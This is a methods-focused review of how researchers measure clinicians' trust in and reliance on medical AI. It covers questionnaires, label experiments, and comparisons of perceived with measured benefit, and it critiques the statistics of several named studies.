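Participants treated the "highly sensitive" patients much more often and thought the drug worked better for them. Vinas and colleagues conclude that the doctors failed to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. In the first experiment, though, that evidence was hard to interpret. An average participant treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. With the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. The labels would therefore seem right, even though more of the first group recovered because more of them had been treated. To discover this, participants had to compare the two groups among treated patients only, or among untreated patients only,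 and they had left just about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

The second experiment is stronger evidence of a failure to learn. Recovery was equally common in both groups, however many patients the participant treated. Among patients labelled less sensitive, participants treated an average of 11 and left 19 untreated, which gave them a reasonable comparison. Yet their average rating for this group was 47, when the correct answer was 0.

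Some of that error may come from how participants understood the question. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. A participant who reported how often treated patients recovered would answer 70 in both experiments. The averages for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70. Under either reading, the ratings should have been the same for both labels, so this misunderstanding cannot explain the gap of about 20 points between them.

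The experiments also don't show that the AI caused this pattern. No group received labels from a human expert or worked without labels, and an earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among internet volunteers who weren't explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues add that following the labels may have been reasonable at first, since participants knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was unreliable.

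Researchers could have some participants watch a fixed series in which half of the patients in each group receive the drug. These participants would see balanced evidence, whatever they believed about the labels. If they still rated the drug as more effective for "highly sensitive" patients, the cause would be their interpretation of the evidence. If the difference in ratings disappeared, the cause would be their own choice of whom to treat, and the mistakes of an AI that influences treatment decisions on a real ward could go unnoticed for the same reason.

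## Measure attitudes with questionnaires and with labels

Researchers can find out what clinicians think of an AI by asking them directly. They can also give everyone the same advice, tell some clinicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and compare the responses.

### What to ask, and when

Studies use the word "trust" for several attitudes that don't always go together. A doctor may trust a tool but not want to use it because it slows down the clinic. Another may distrust computers in general but have learned that one particular tool reads ECGs well.

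| Attitude | Sample item | When to ask | What the answer may predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust technology | "Technology is reliable" | Before the first case | Trust in an unfamiliar system |
| Trust in this system | "I believe in the system" | After the last case, or about each recommendation | How readily the clinician follows advice, right or wrong |
| Confidence in one's own answer | "How sure are you of this diagnosis?" | After the first answer, before the advice | Whether the clinician will change that answer |
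| Usefulness | "AI improves accuracy of decisions" | After using the system | Willingness to keep using it |
| Intention to use | "I would like to use AI in my clinical practice" | Before the first case and again at the end | Uptake, if use is voluntary |

The items on disposition and trust come from questionnaires that Küper and colleagues gave the German dermatologists. The intention item comes from Choudhury and colleagues' study of 68 clinicians. The usefulness item comes from a survey of hospital staff by Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. The confidence item uses typical wording.

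Experience with the AI can change how participants answer a questionnaire, so its timing matters. The dermatologists filled in all their questionnaires after judging the 24 lesions, so their views on technology in general may partly reflect the AI they had just used. They also received a summary showing which of the AI's classifications were right. Researchers should ask about trust before showing such a summary. Otherwise, participants will rate the AI's record instead of reporting the impression that guided their decisions.

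Questions about each recommendation are closer to the decision, but they may make clinicians think harder about the advice than they otherwise would. To limit this, Choudhury and colleagues put the choice to accept or reject above the trust questions. But everything was on one screen, so participants could read the trust questions before choosing. It would have been safer to show those questions on a separate screen after the choice.

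Küper and colleagues inferred the dermatologists' confidence from their first answers instead of asking about it. They counted an answer as confident if the slider was within 20 points of either end. This complicates the analysis because confident right answers start farther from the point where the study scores them as wrong. Suppose two dermatologists correctly rate a benign lesion, one at 5 and the other at 38, and then see wrong advice. The first has to move 36 points before the study scores the answer as wrong, while the second has to move only 3. Confident dermatologists kept more of their right answers, but the scoring would produce some of that result even if everyone moved equally far. Küper and colleagues suggest that future studies ask about confidence directly.

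Trust scales also have no correct score, because a rating of 4 out of 5 may be too high for one system and too low for another. To find out whether clinicians trust an AI too much, researchers can ask them how many of its next ten recommendations they expect to be right, then compare their answers with the AI's actual accuracy.

### Internal consistency

Questionnaires usually have several items for each attitude, so that one misread question does little damage. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to those items go together. If the answers to each item are about equally spread out, the formula is:

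alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here, *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. Three items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.75. Six items with the same correlation have an alpha of 0.86, so a scale can reach a higher alpha just by being longer.

Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable alpha. In Darla and colleagues' survey, a three-item scale of trust had an alpha of 0.743, and a six-item scale of what matters when a hospital introduces AI had an alpha of 0.740. By the formula, the average correlation was about 0.49 among the trust items but only 0.32 among the others, so the trust items were more consistent with each other despite the similar alphas.

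A high alpha does not show that a scale measures what its name suggests. One of the three trust items in that survey was "Understanding AI outputs increases trust". A clinician who distrusts AI because it is opaque could strongly agree, which would raise their trust score. Another item, "AI provides reliable insights", is much closer to what most people mean by trust, and its average rating was 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.14 for the item about understanding.

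A very high alpha can also be a warning sign. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. Alpha ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 across the cases. With three items, an alpha of 0.96 implies an average correlation of about 0.89 between items, so participants were barely distinguishing transparency from trust. They may have based all three answers on one overall impression.

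Even a consistent scale that measures the right attitude may predict behaviour poorly if the measure of behaviour is unreliable. In the standard model of measurement error, the two are linked as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the behaviour measure)

The dermatologists' trust scale had an alpha of 0.9, but their individual scores for relative self-reliance (RSR) were based on very few cases. If the reliability of those scores were 0.4, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as 0.35 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.21. Adding trust items would hardly help, because the low reliability comes from the small number of cases.

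### Trust and reliance among the dermatologists

Küper and colleagues tested whether trust in the AI predicted three measures of reliance: weight of advice, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and RSR. Trust predicted all three, but their paper greatly overstates two of the relationships.

The shares of variation that the same paper reports for RAIR and RSR are inconsistent with its *F* statistics. With one predictor, the share explained is *F* / (*F* + residual degrees of freedom), and the paper gives 222 degrees of freedom.

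| Measure of reliance | *F* | Share explained, as printed | Share implied by *F* | Implied correlation (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 13.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.24 |
| RAIR | 13.9 | 24.1% | 5.9% | 0.24 |
| RSR | 10.2 | 21% | 4.4% | 0.21 |

The printed figures for RAIR and RSR match the correlations, so they are probably missing the squaring step. Trust therefore explained about 6% of the variation in RAIR and 4% in RSR. The paper's discussion repeats the 24.1%, so readers who cite it will overstate how much trust explained by a factor of about four. The paper also reports that a further analysis, which added confidence in the first answer, explained 25% of the variation in reliance, but the *F* statistic implies about 8%.

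For each extra point of trust on the five-point scale, RAIR was about 5 percentage points higher and RSR about 7 points lower. (The paper prints the RSR coefficient without its minus sign, but the *t* statistic and the text both show it was negative.) Dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed more of both its good and its bad advice. The average dermatologist had 6.2 chances to correct a mistake and 2.6 chances to be misled, so an extra point of trust would mean about 0.31 more corrections and 0.18 more right answers lost. The net gain is roughly one-eighth of a right answer over 24 lesions, so the scale gave some indication of who would follow the AI, but not of how well they would separate good advice from bad.

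Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology reported more trust in this AI, while those with more years in dermatology reported less. Interest in technology, a sense of control over it and enjoyment of hard thinking did not clearly predict trust or reliance.

They conclude that disposition influenced reliance through trust. The estimated effect is small, about 2.4 percentage points of weight of advice for each point of disposition. It is also uncertain whether trust affected reliance or the reverse, because the dermatologists reported their trust after making their decisions. Some may have rejected most of the advice for other reasons, then reported low trust to match their decisions. Measuring trust after a few practice cases, before the scored ones, would make the direction clearer.

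### Trust in each recommendation

In a pilot published in October 2026, Choudhury and colleagues recorded participants' trust and decision for every recommendation. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The researchers describe this as a possible gap between what clinicians feel and what they do.

The averages are also compatible with no gap. Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. Suppose they accepted exactly the recommendations they trusted, and rated those an average of 2.3 points higher on the seven-point scale than the ones they rejected. Average trust would then be 2.3 × 0.335 = 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations, which is the difference the study found. In that case, clinicians accepted wrong advice because they believed it, and the problem would be that they misjudged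 the advice, not that they failed to act on their doubts.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to compare the same person's trust in recommendations they accepted and recommendations they rejected. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this link. Anyone who uses their data to test it should leave out the item about acting on the recommendation, because participants answered it just after saying whether they accepted the recommendation. Otherwise, the trust score would predict acceptance partly because one of its items repeats that answer.

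The pilot also compared two attitudes that participants reported before the first case. Each extra point on the five-point scale for intention to use AI was associated with 0.39 points more trust in the individual recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.67). General trust in AI did not clearly predict trust in the recommendations (0.07, −0.11 to 0.26). These results are not enough to conclude that intention is the better question to ask, because the intervals overlap and the model included both attitudes at once, which makes them hard to separate if they usually go together. The analysis also used one set of ratings to predict another, so it does not show that either attitude predicts what clinicians accept.

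Confidence also needs to be measured carefully. The pilot's self-confidence scale covered persistence and success in life, with items such as "I keep trying even after others have given up". A nurse could score highly and still be unsure whether a particular patient has pneumonia, so it is unsurprising that the scale did not clearly predict average trust in the recommendations.

Repeated ratings can show changes that a single question at the end would not capture. In one study, the first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 on the fourth to 3.6 on the fifth, before participants learned that it was wrong. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Trust declined gradually over the whole sequence in one set but not in the other. The sets contained different cases, and only one had a 45-second limit, so the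 study cannot show why.

The results may not carry over to other clinicians or better systems. The AI was right on only 10 of the 21 cases, and participants received feedback and points after each case, so they had good reason to become wary of its advice. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently checked that they were nurses or doctors.

### Opinions without cases

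Many surveys ask about AI without giving clinicians a case to diagnose. Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% said they would for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

These answers may help a hospital decide where to introduce AI and what objections to expect. They cannot show whether staff would follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, because respondents were given no advice to judge. Most respondents (35 of 57) had never used AI in clinical practice, so their answers were largely expectations. Two people who gave the same rating may also have had different systems in mind, since "AI" could mean anything from a sepsis alarm to a chatbot.

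Answers may also depend on how specific the question is. Darla and colleagues took five of the clinicians through a case of septic shock, in which infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. They were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as the first dose of fluid, and more open to it for complex ones, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. In the survey, trust was lowest where patients were sickest or had no diagnosis yet. Both findings can be true, because a very sick patient may need simple decisions as well as hard ones. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but a hospital that read only the survey might keep AI out of the decisions for which these doctors and advanced practice providers most wanted help.

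Varying the scenario at random lets researchers test which features change doctors' confidence in a tool. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, asked 420 American doctors about an AI tool in primary care scenarios. The scenarios varied in whether the decision was a prescription or a referral, how much the doctor learned about the tool, and whether it recommended treatment. The answers still measure how effective doctors think the tool is, which may differ from how much it would help them.

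### The same advice under two labels

Clinicians may not know how much they trust AI, or may give the answer they think a modern doctor should give. Label experiments reduce this problem. Researchers write one piece of advice, tell a random half of the participants that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from a person, and compare the two groups. Since the advice is identical, a difference beyond chance must come from the label. Researchers call a preference for the human label "algorithm aversion" and a preference for the AI label "algorithm appreciation."

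Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran such an experiment in *Do as AI say*, with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two randomly chosen cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors were told that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. All the doctors rated the quality of the advice and gave their own diagnosis.

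Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when it carried the AI label, roughly half the difference between their ratings of right and wrong advice. For the other doctors, the label made a difference of 0.22 points, which could be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion, but the evidence that the two groups differed is weak, because the gap between 0.53 and 0.22 could also easily be due to chance.

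The label did not clearly affect diagnoses in either group, but wrong advice did. The approximate accuracies below combine figures from the paper.

| | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% |
| Internal and emergency medicine doctors | 75% | 38% |

Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so these gaps of about 40 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. The results also don't rule out a moderate effect of the label. For radiologists, the odds of a correct diagnosis differed between the labels by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 2.2.

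Still, radiologists who rated AI advice lower showed no clear sign of resisting it better. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to change a decision, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought. A simpler possibility is that a radiologist can think slightly less of a suggestion and still have no better diagnosis to offer.

Gaube and colleagues measured doctors' personal characteristics, but none predicted which doctors would be misled. They counted doctors as "susceptible" if they misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, which 28% of the radiologists did. But about 25% would have done so by chance if all radiologists were equally easy to mislead. Two wrong recommendations per person are too few to reveal a lasting difference that a questionnaire could predict, as with the "deferential" participants in the melanoma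 experiment.

Other label experiments also show that opinions can shift more than decisions do. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a 2026 experiment that did not involve clinicians, people found advice more credible when it was labeled as coming from a human nurse rather than an AI. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the label accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility, but only 1% of the variation in whether people thought a character in a story should take the advice.

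Researchers can elicit opinions closer to clinical decisions by asking about specific parts of the AI's output. In a 2023 experiment, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated a summary of a patient's notes for accuracy and usefulness. They separately rated their agreement with the treatment recommendation and their confidence that it was right for the patient. The study reports a preference for human-derived support. Agreement with a recommendation is still an opinion, but it is closer to a treatment decision than a rating of usefulness is.

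Internal medicine doctors may be less sensitive to the label. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news article published in October, describes a randomised study of consultation advice with doctors on internal medicine faculties. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whatever they believed the source to be. This fits the result for doctors outside radiology in Gaube and colleagues' experiment.

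Similar adoption rates under both labels are evidence against a strong aversion to AI, but they don't show that doctors judge its advice well, because doctors who accepted every recommendation would also have equal rates. Showing that the rates are nearly the same also requires a large study. If doctors adopt 60% of recommendations under each label, researchers need about 740 independent recommendations per label to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points, and more if each doctor judges several.

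To show that belief about the source changes ratings, researchers must assign the label at random rather than have participants guess the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a 2025 study, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without being told who wrote it. Their guesses about the author were about as accurate as chance, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. The study interprets this as a bias towards human experts, but clinicians may have guessed that an expert wrote the advice because they liked it.

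## Compare perceived with measured benefit

After working through a set of cases with an AI, most clinicians have an opinion about whether it helped them. Researchers who recorded the clinicians' first and final answers can check that opinion, but only if the question they asked matches what they measured.

### Four meanings of perceived benefit

Papers use "perceived benefit" for at least four different things.

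| Meaning | Sample question | Sample answer | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How useful was the AI?" | 4 out of 5 | None |
| Felt influence | "How much did the AI affect your decisions?" | "A lot" | How far answers moved towards the advice |
| Added confidence | "How sure are you of this diagnosis?", with and without the AI | 4 out of 5, up from 3 | Accuracy with and without the AI |
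| Estimated gain | "How many more cases did you get right because of the AI?" | 3 out of 20 | Change in the number of right answers |

Only a doctor's own estimate of how much the AI improved their accuracy is in the same unit as the measured gain. If a doctor rates an AI 4 out of 5 for usefulness and it raised their accuracy by 5 percentage points, researchers can't tell whether the rating was too high. They can still check whether doctors who gave higher ratings gained more. But even a perfect correlation would not show that the doctors were right about the size of the benefit, because they could all be overestimating it by 20 points.

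Confidence can serve as an estimate of accuracy if clinicians give it as a percentage. Someone who is 80% sure of each answer expects to be right in 80% of cases. If average confidence rises from 60% to 80% with the AI while accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, the clinicians in effect expected a gain of 20 percentage points and got 5. Ratings from 1 to 5 don't allow this calculation because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a known percentage.

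### Calculate the gap

In a second-opinion study, the comparison takes four steps:

1. After the last case, and before showing any results, ask each clinician how many of their first answers were right and how many of their final answers. The difference is the estimated gain.
2. Calculate the measured gain for the same clinician on the same cases: errors corrected minus errors introduced, divided by the number of cases.
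3. Subtract the measured gain from the estimated gain. A positive gap means that the clinician overestimated the benefit.
4. Report the average gap and how much it varies between clinicians.

A clinician's answer to how often the AI helped is hard to interpret. Suppose a clinician says that it helped in 8 of 20 cases, or 40%. The recorded diagnoses show that the clinician corrected two errors after seeing the advice and introduced one, a net gain of one case, or 5 percentage points. The gap between perceived and measured benefit then appears to be 35 points.

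Much of that gap may come from how the question was asked. In five of the eight cases, the AI might have agreed with the clinician's first answer, which was reassuring but changed nothing. In the other three, the clinician switched to the AI's answer and could not know that one of the switches was a mistake. If asked instead how many first answers and how many final answers were right, the same clinician might say 13 and 16. The estimated gain would then be 15 points and the gap would be 10.

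The average gap can hide large errors. Here are five invented clinicians who each judged 20 cases:

| Clinician | Estimated gain (points) | Measured gain (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| B | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| E | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 0 |

On average, these clinicians estimated the benefit exactly, but four of the five were wrong by at least 10 points. Clinician B might recommend buying the system even though it gave B no benefit, and clinician D might stop using it even though it helped.

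If the reference diagnoses are right, each gap between perceived and measured benefit is exact for those 20 cases but a much weaker guide to other cases. Clinician A corrected two errors and introduced one, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −12 to 22 points for the long-run gain. A's estimate of 15 points was too high for these cases but could be right for the long-run gain.

If clinicians see the advice from the start, researchers can instead compare the average estimate with the difference in accuracy between randomised groups. They can do the same for time by asking clinicians how many minutes the AI saved per case, then comparing the answer with the difference in logged times between cases randomly assigned to be done with or without it.

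Very few studies of clinical AI seem to ask for estimates like these. Most evidence on perceived benefit concerns clinicians' satisfaction, their confidence or how much they felt the AI influenced them. It can suggest that clinicians misjudge the benefit, but not by how many points.

### Felt influence on prescribing

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a blood-pressure drug for 16 patients with sepsis, presented on a computer. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with a list of the factors behind it.

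When doctors saw the AI's suggestion, they chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml per hour from doses chosen for the same patients without advice. When they also saw the explanation, the average difference was 85 ml per hour, so the explanations did not seem to add to the AI's influence. The doctors later rated how useful the explanations were, but these ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

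That conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the result is weak evidence that doctors misjudge what influences them. Doctors were asked how useful the explanation was, and a doctor might find it useful because it exposed a bad suggestion. That doctor would rate the explanation highly and ignore the advice, which would weaken the correlation even though the rating was honest and well founded. The researchers also didn't record which dose doctors chose before seeing the AI's advice, so their measure of adherence included doses that would have matched the AI's anyway.

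Perceived and measured benefit agree more closely in the group averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the explanations 2.22 on average and consultants rated them 1.97. The explanations added little influence and received low ratings, so the doctors as a group may have judged their value fairly accurately.

In the later eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, 19 doctors gave the explanations in general an average rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave only 1.4 to one that used examples from the AI's training data. Yet they looked at this explanation 6.1 times as much as its size on the screen would predict, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 times for the other three. They may have found it confusing. To find out whether doctors know how much an AI influences them, researchers could record the dose each doctor chooses before and after the advice, then ask the doctors how much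 they think they changed it.

### Confidence in skin cancer diagnoses

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles. They first worked alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation that named suspicious features and outlined them on the image. Average balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The last increase could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34), but the paper reports that explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust in the AI by 17.5%.

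Both percentages make the change look larger than it was. In the same paper, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, increases of roughly 3.5% each. The researchers probably calculated a percentage change for each pair of ratings and then averaged the percentages. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 (+100%) and another falls from 8 to 4 (−50%), the average change is +25%, although the average rating stays at 6. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, October 2026), a review of skin cancer AI, repeats both percentages.

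The finding that confidence rose but accuracy did not is also uncertain. Judging by the *p*-value, explanations could have changed accuracy by anything from about −1 to 3 points. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up study with similar explanations, found a gain of 2.8 points, which is within that range. Explanations may have helped a little in both studies. But in both, the phase with explanations always came second and used the same images, so familiarity with the images could also have raised accuracy and confidence.

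Researchers can learn more by measuring confidence in right answers separately from confidence in wrong ones. Doctors who become surer of correct diagnoses may order fewer unnecessary biopsies, which is a benefit even if accuracy stays the same, but doctors are less likely to seek another opinion when they become surer of an incorrect diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 63% of the time without explanations and 68% with them. That difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat added confidence as a benefit in itself.

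Studies also need to measure how confident clinicians are without the AI. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians in a control group rated their confidence in the assessments and plans they had drafted. Their confidence did not predict how complete independent raters judged those sections to be. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were less confident, and their confidence ratings matched the independent ratings better. If physicians in an AI study are overconfident, some of them may have been overconfident before they saw any advice.

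### Usefulness and felt workload

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a system that predicts a patient's risk and displays it with interactive charts and a written summary. Sixteen clinicians and trainees in nephrology and obstetrics judged either dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year or pregnant women's risk of giving birth early. Each judged five cases with AICare and five with a static summary of the patient's records.

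| Result | Without AICare | With AICare | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (of 100) | | 79.7 | |
| Confidence (of 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Felt workload (of 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Time per case (12 clinicians) | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | 0.77 |
| Accuracy (8 clinicians) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.62 |

The accuracy result in the table is too imprecise to show that clinicians overrated AICare. It comes from eight clinicians at one hospital, who were right in 25 of 40 cases without AICare and 29 of 40 with it. Four extra right answers are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Because one answer changes a clinician's accuracy by 20 points, the study could easily detect an increase in confidence and miss an equally real increase in accuracy.

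Junior clinicians rated AICare higher than senior ones did (84.8 against 75.7). At the hospital where the researchers measured accuracy, the juniors' right answers fell from 11 to 9 out of 15, while the seniors' rose from 14 to 20 out of 25. The juniors' decline is a difference of two answers from three people, which is weak evidence that inexperienced clinicians like the system most and benefit least. The three may not all have been inexperienced. The paper defines juniors as having five years' experience or less, but its list of participants includes only one such person at that hospital. The group sizes would match the list if the researchers also counted two nurses, each with 11 to 15 years' experience, as juniors.

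The workload result is different because workload here means how demanding the work felt, which clinicians can't misjudge in the way they can misjudge their accuracy. Less demanding work is a benefit if accuracy holds up. But AICare's interactive charts alone might have made the work easier, since clinicians without AICare didn't have them. A third condition with the charts but without the AI's predictions would test this.

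### What ratings alone can support

Some studies collect only participants' ratings. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026), 29 doctors and medical students in Portugal used an AI assistant that searches medical sources and answers questions. After each of five working days, they rated how strongly they agreed that the assistant had saved them time (average 4.27 out of 5) and improved their decisions (4.16).

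These ratings are good evidence that respondents liked the assistant but little evidence of how much time it saved, since a doctor might strongly agree after saving either two minutes or an hour. Nobody timed the work or checked the decisions, and there was no comparison group. Corga da Silva and colleagues, who are affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, call the findings preliminary and recommend controlled studies with objective measures.

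Missing responses can also make satisfaction look higher than it is. The study reports a Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of people very likely to recommend a product (9 or 10 out of 10) minus the percentage unlikely to (0 to 6). The score was 81, but only 16 of the 29 participants answered. If the other 13 had all answered 7 or 8, the score would have been 45, which the paper presents as a conservative estimate. If all 13 had answered 6 or lower, it would have been 0.

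Clinicians also sometimes report less benefit from AI than they expected. RT Medical's *What radiologists expected from AI, and what they report* describes a survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging about AI for detecting breast cancer. Before their departments introduced it, 59% expected to call fewer women back for further tests, but only 35% reported that this had happened. Similarly, 36% expected fewer unnecessary biopsies, and 9% reported a reduction. The survey is evidence that clinicians don't praise every AI tool they are given.

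But these figures compare one perception with another. They count the radiologists who noticed a change, not the women called back, so the true recall rate could have fallen sharply or stayed the same. Hospitals that record recalls and biopsies could check this if they know their rates from before they introduced the AI.

Clinicians can also rate the AI's work. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank analyses of clinical cases, some written by language models and some by other physicians, and used these judgments to calculate a "perceived capability" score for each model. Models that did better on medical benchmarks also had higher perceived capability, but the gains in perceived capability shrank as benchmark scores rose. The physicians may have had trouble telling strong models apart, or the benchmarks may reward knowledge that adds little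 to the analysis of a case. In either case, the scores measure how good the models seemed to physicians, who may rate an analysis highly even if reading it doesn't improve their diagnoses.

Ocker-Serger and colleagues found 33 studies of skin cancer AI that reported more than technical performance. Of these, 28 reported outcomes such as confidence, workflow or acceptance, while only 5 reported clinical or prognostic outcomes. Only one of those five directly measured a change in how doctors managed patients. With AI, the doctors in that study would have removed 84 of 190 harmless moles instead of 104, without missing any melanomas.

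### When perception and measurement agree

Perceived and measured benefit often agree in direction. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, family doctors in Madrid produced better lists of diagnoses with the assistant, and they rated it 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.46 for satisfaction.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger example. It reports a randomised trial of RaDaR, an open-source language model trained to diagnose rare diseases. Seventy-six physicians first diagnosed five cases without help, then diagnosed them again using either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR.

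| | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Helpfulness (of 5) | 3.36 | 4.19 |
| Average time | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

The physicians with RaDaR gained more than those with ordinary internet search and rated their help more highly, at 4.19 compared with 3.36. If the trial had studied RaDaR alone, readers might have credited the whole 4.19 to the AI, without knowing that internet search also rated fairly well.

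Physicians were worse at telling which of their answers were right when they used RaDaR. They reported high or very high confidence in 66% of wrong diagnoses with RaDaR and 27% without it. The published percentages imply 60 confident wrong answers in 180 cases with RaDaR, compared with 39 in 200 with search alone. RaDaR therefore reduced the number of wrong diagnoses but increased the number made with confidence. Measuring only accuracy and helpfulness would miss this risk.

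### Why clinicians might misjudge the benefit

One possible reason is that clinicians rarely find out which of their changes were mistakes. The German dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 221 of 5,352 decisions, correcting 139 errors and abandoning 82 correct answers. A dermatologist who switches presumably believes the new answer is better. If all 221 switches felt like corrections, the dermatologists would estimate a gain of 4.1 percentage points, when the net gain from switching was 1.1. They could therefore overestimate the benefit almost fourfold without being biased in favour of the AI.

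Researchers can test whether a lack of feedback contributes to the gap between perceived and measured gain. After the clinicians have finished all their cases, researchers show a random half of them the reference diagnoses, then ask everyone to estimate their gain. The decisions are already final, so the feedback can't change the measured gain. If the gap is smaller in the group that saw the diagnoses, lack of feedback explains at least part of it.

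Clinicians may also feel helped when the AI simply agrees with them. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, average trust in the AI was 7.55 when clinicians agreed with its diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. Some of that difference must exist because people accept advice they trust, but confirmation could also make an AI seem more helpful than it was. To test this, researchers could give half of the clinicians ten extra cases so easy that both they and the AI will almost certainly be right. Because these cases offer almost no errors to correct, clinicians who receive them are probably counting reassurance as improvement if they credit the AI with more additional right answers than the other clinicians do.

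A third possibility is that clinicians mistake easier work for better or faster work. The three clinicians who lost accuracy with AICare fit this explanation. They appear to be the same three who spent about a third less time on each case with it (75 seconds instead of 111) and checked fewer details than their senior colleagues. But three people could show this pattern by chance. A proper test would give two groups the same advice and patient data, on one clear screen for the first group and across several pages for the second. If the first group believes it gained more accuracy than the second group believes it did, but the measured gains are the same, the ease of the work affected its judgment.

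Some clinicians may give the answer they think the researchers want. According to the paper on the follow-up melanoma study, such expectations can affect ratings of confidence and trust. The pressure would be lower if someone unconnected with the AI's developer collected the estimates anonymously. Randomly assigning clinicians to anonymous or named questionnaires would show how much difference anonymity makes.

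Researchers who can't add extra groups can look at which clinicians have the largest gaps between perceived and measured benefit. If lack of feedback is the main cause, these should be the clinicians who made the most harmful switches. If reassurance is the main cause, they should be the ones whose first answers most often matched the AI's. If reduced effort is the main cause, they should be the ones who reported the largest fall in workload.

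## Judge whether a simulation result will hold in practice

Only 2 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinics, so a hospital choosing an AI system usually has to rely on simulations. Before relying on one, the hospital can compare the simulation's conditions with its own on seven points.

| How the simulation differs from practice | How this could bias reliance | How the bias would show |
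|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice is more common | Clinicians become wary and follow less advice, right or wrong | Acceptance falls after the first obvious mistake |
| Cases are harder | Clinicians doubt their own answers and follow more advice | Acceptance is higher on hard cases than on easy ones |
| Clinicians have more time | Either way, since hurried clinicians may defer to the AI or skip its advice | Under a time limit, RAIR rises and RSR falls if they defer, and the reverse if they skip |
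| Clinicians learn the right answer immediately | They discover the AI's weaknesses faster than they would at work | RAIR and RSR both rise during the session |
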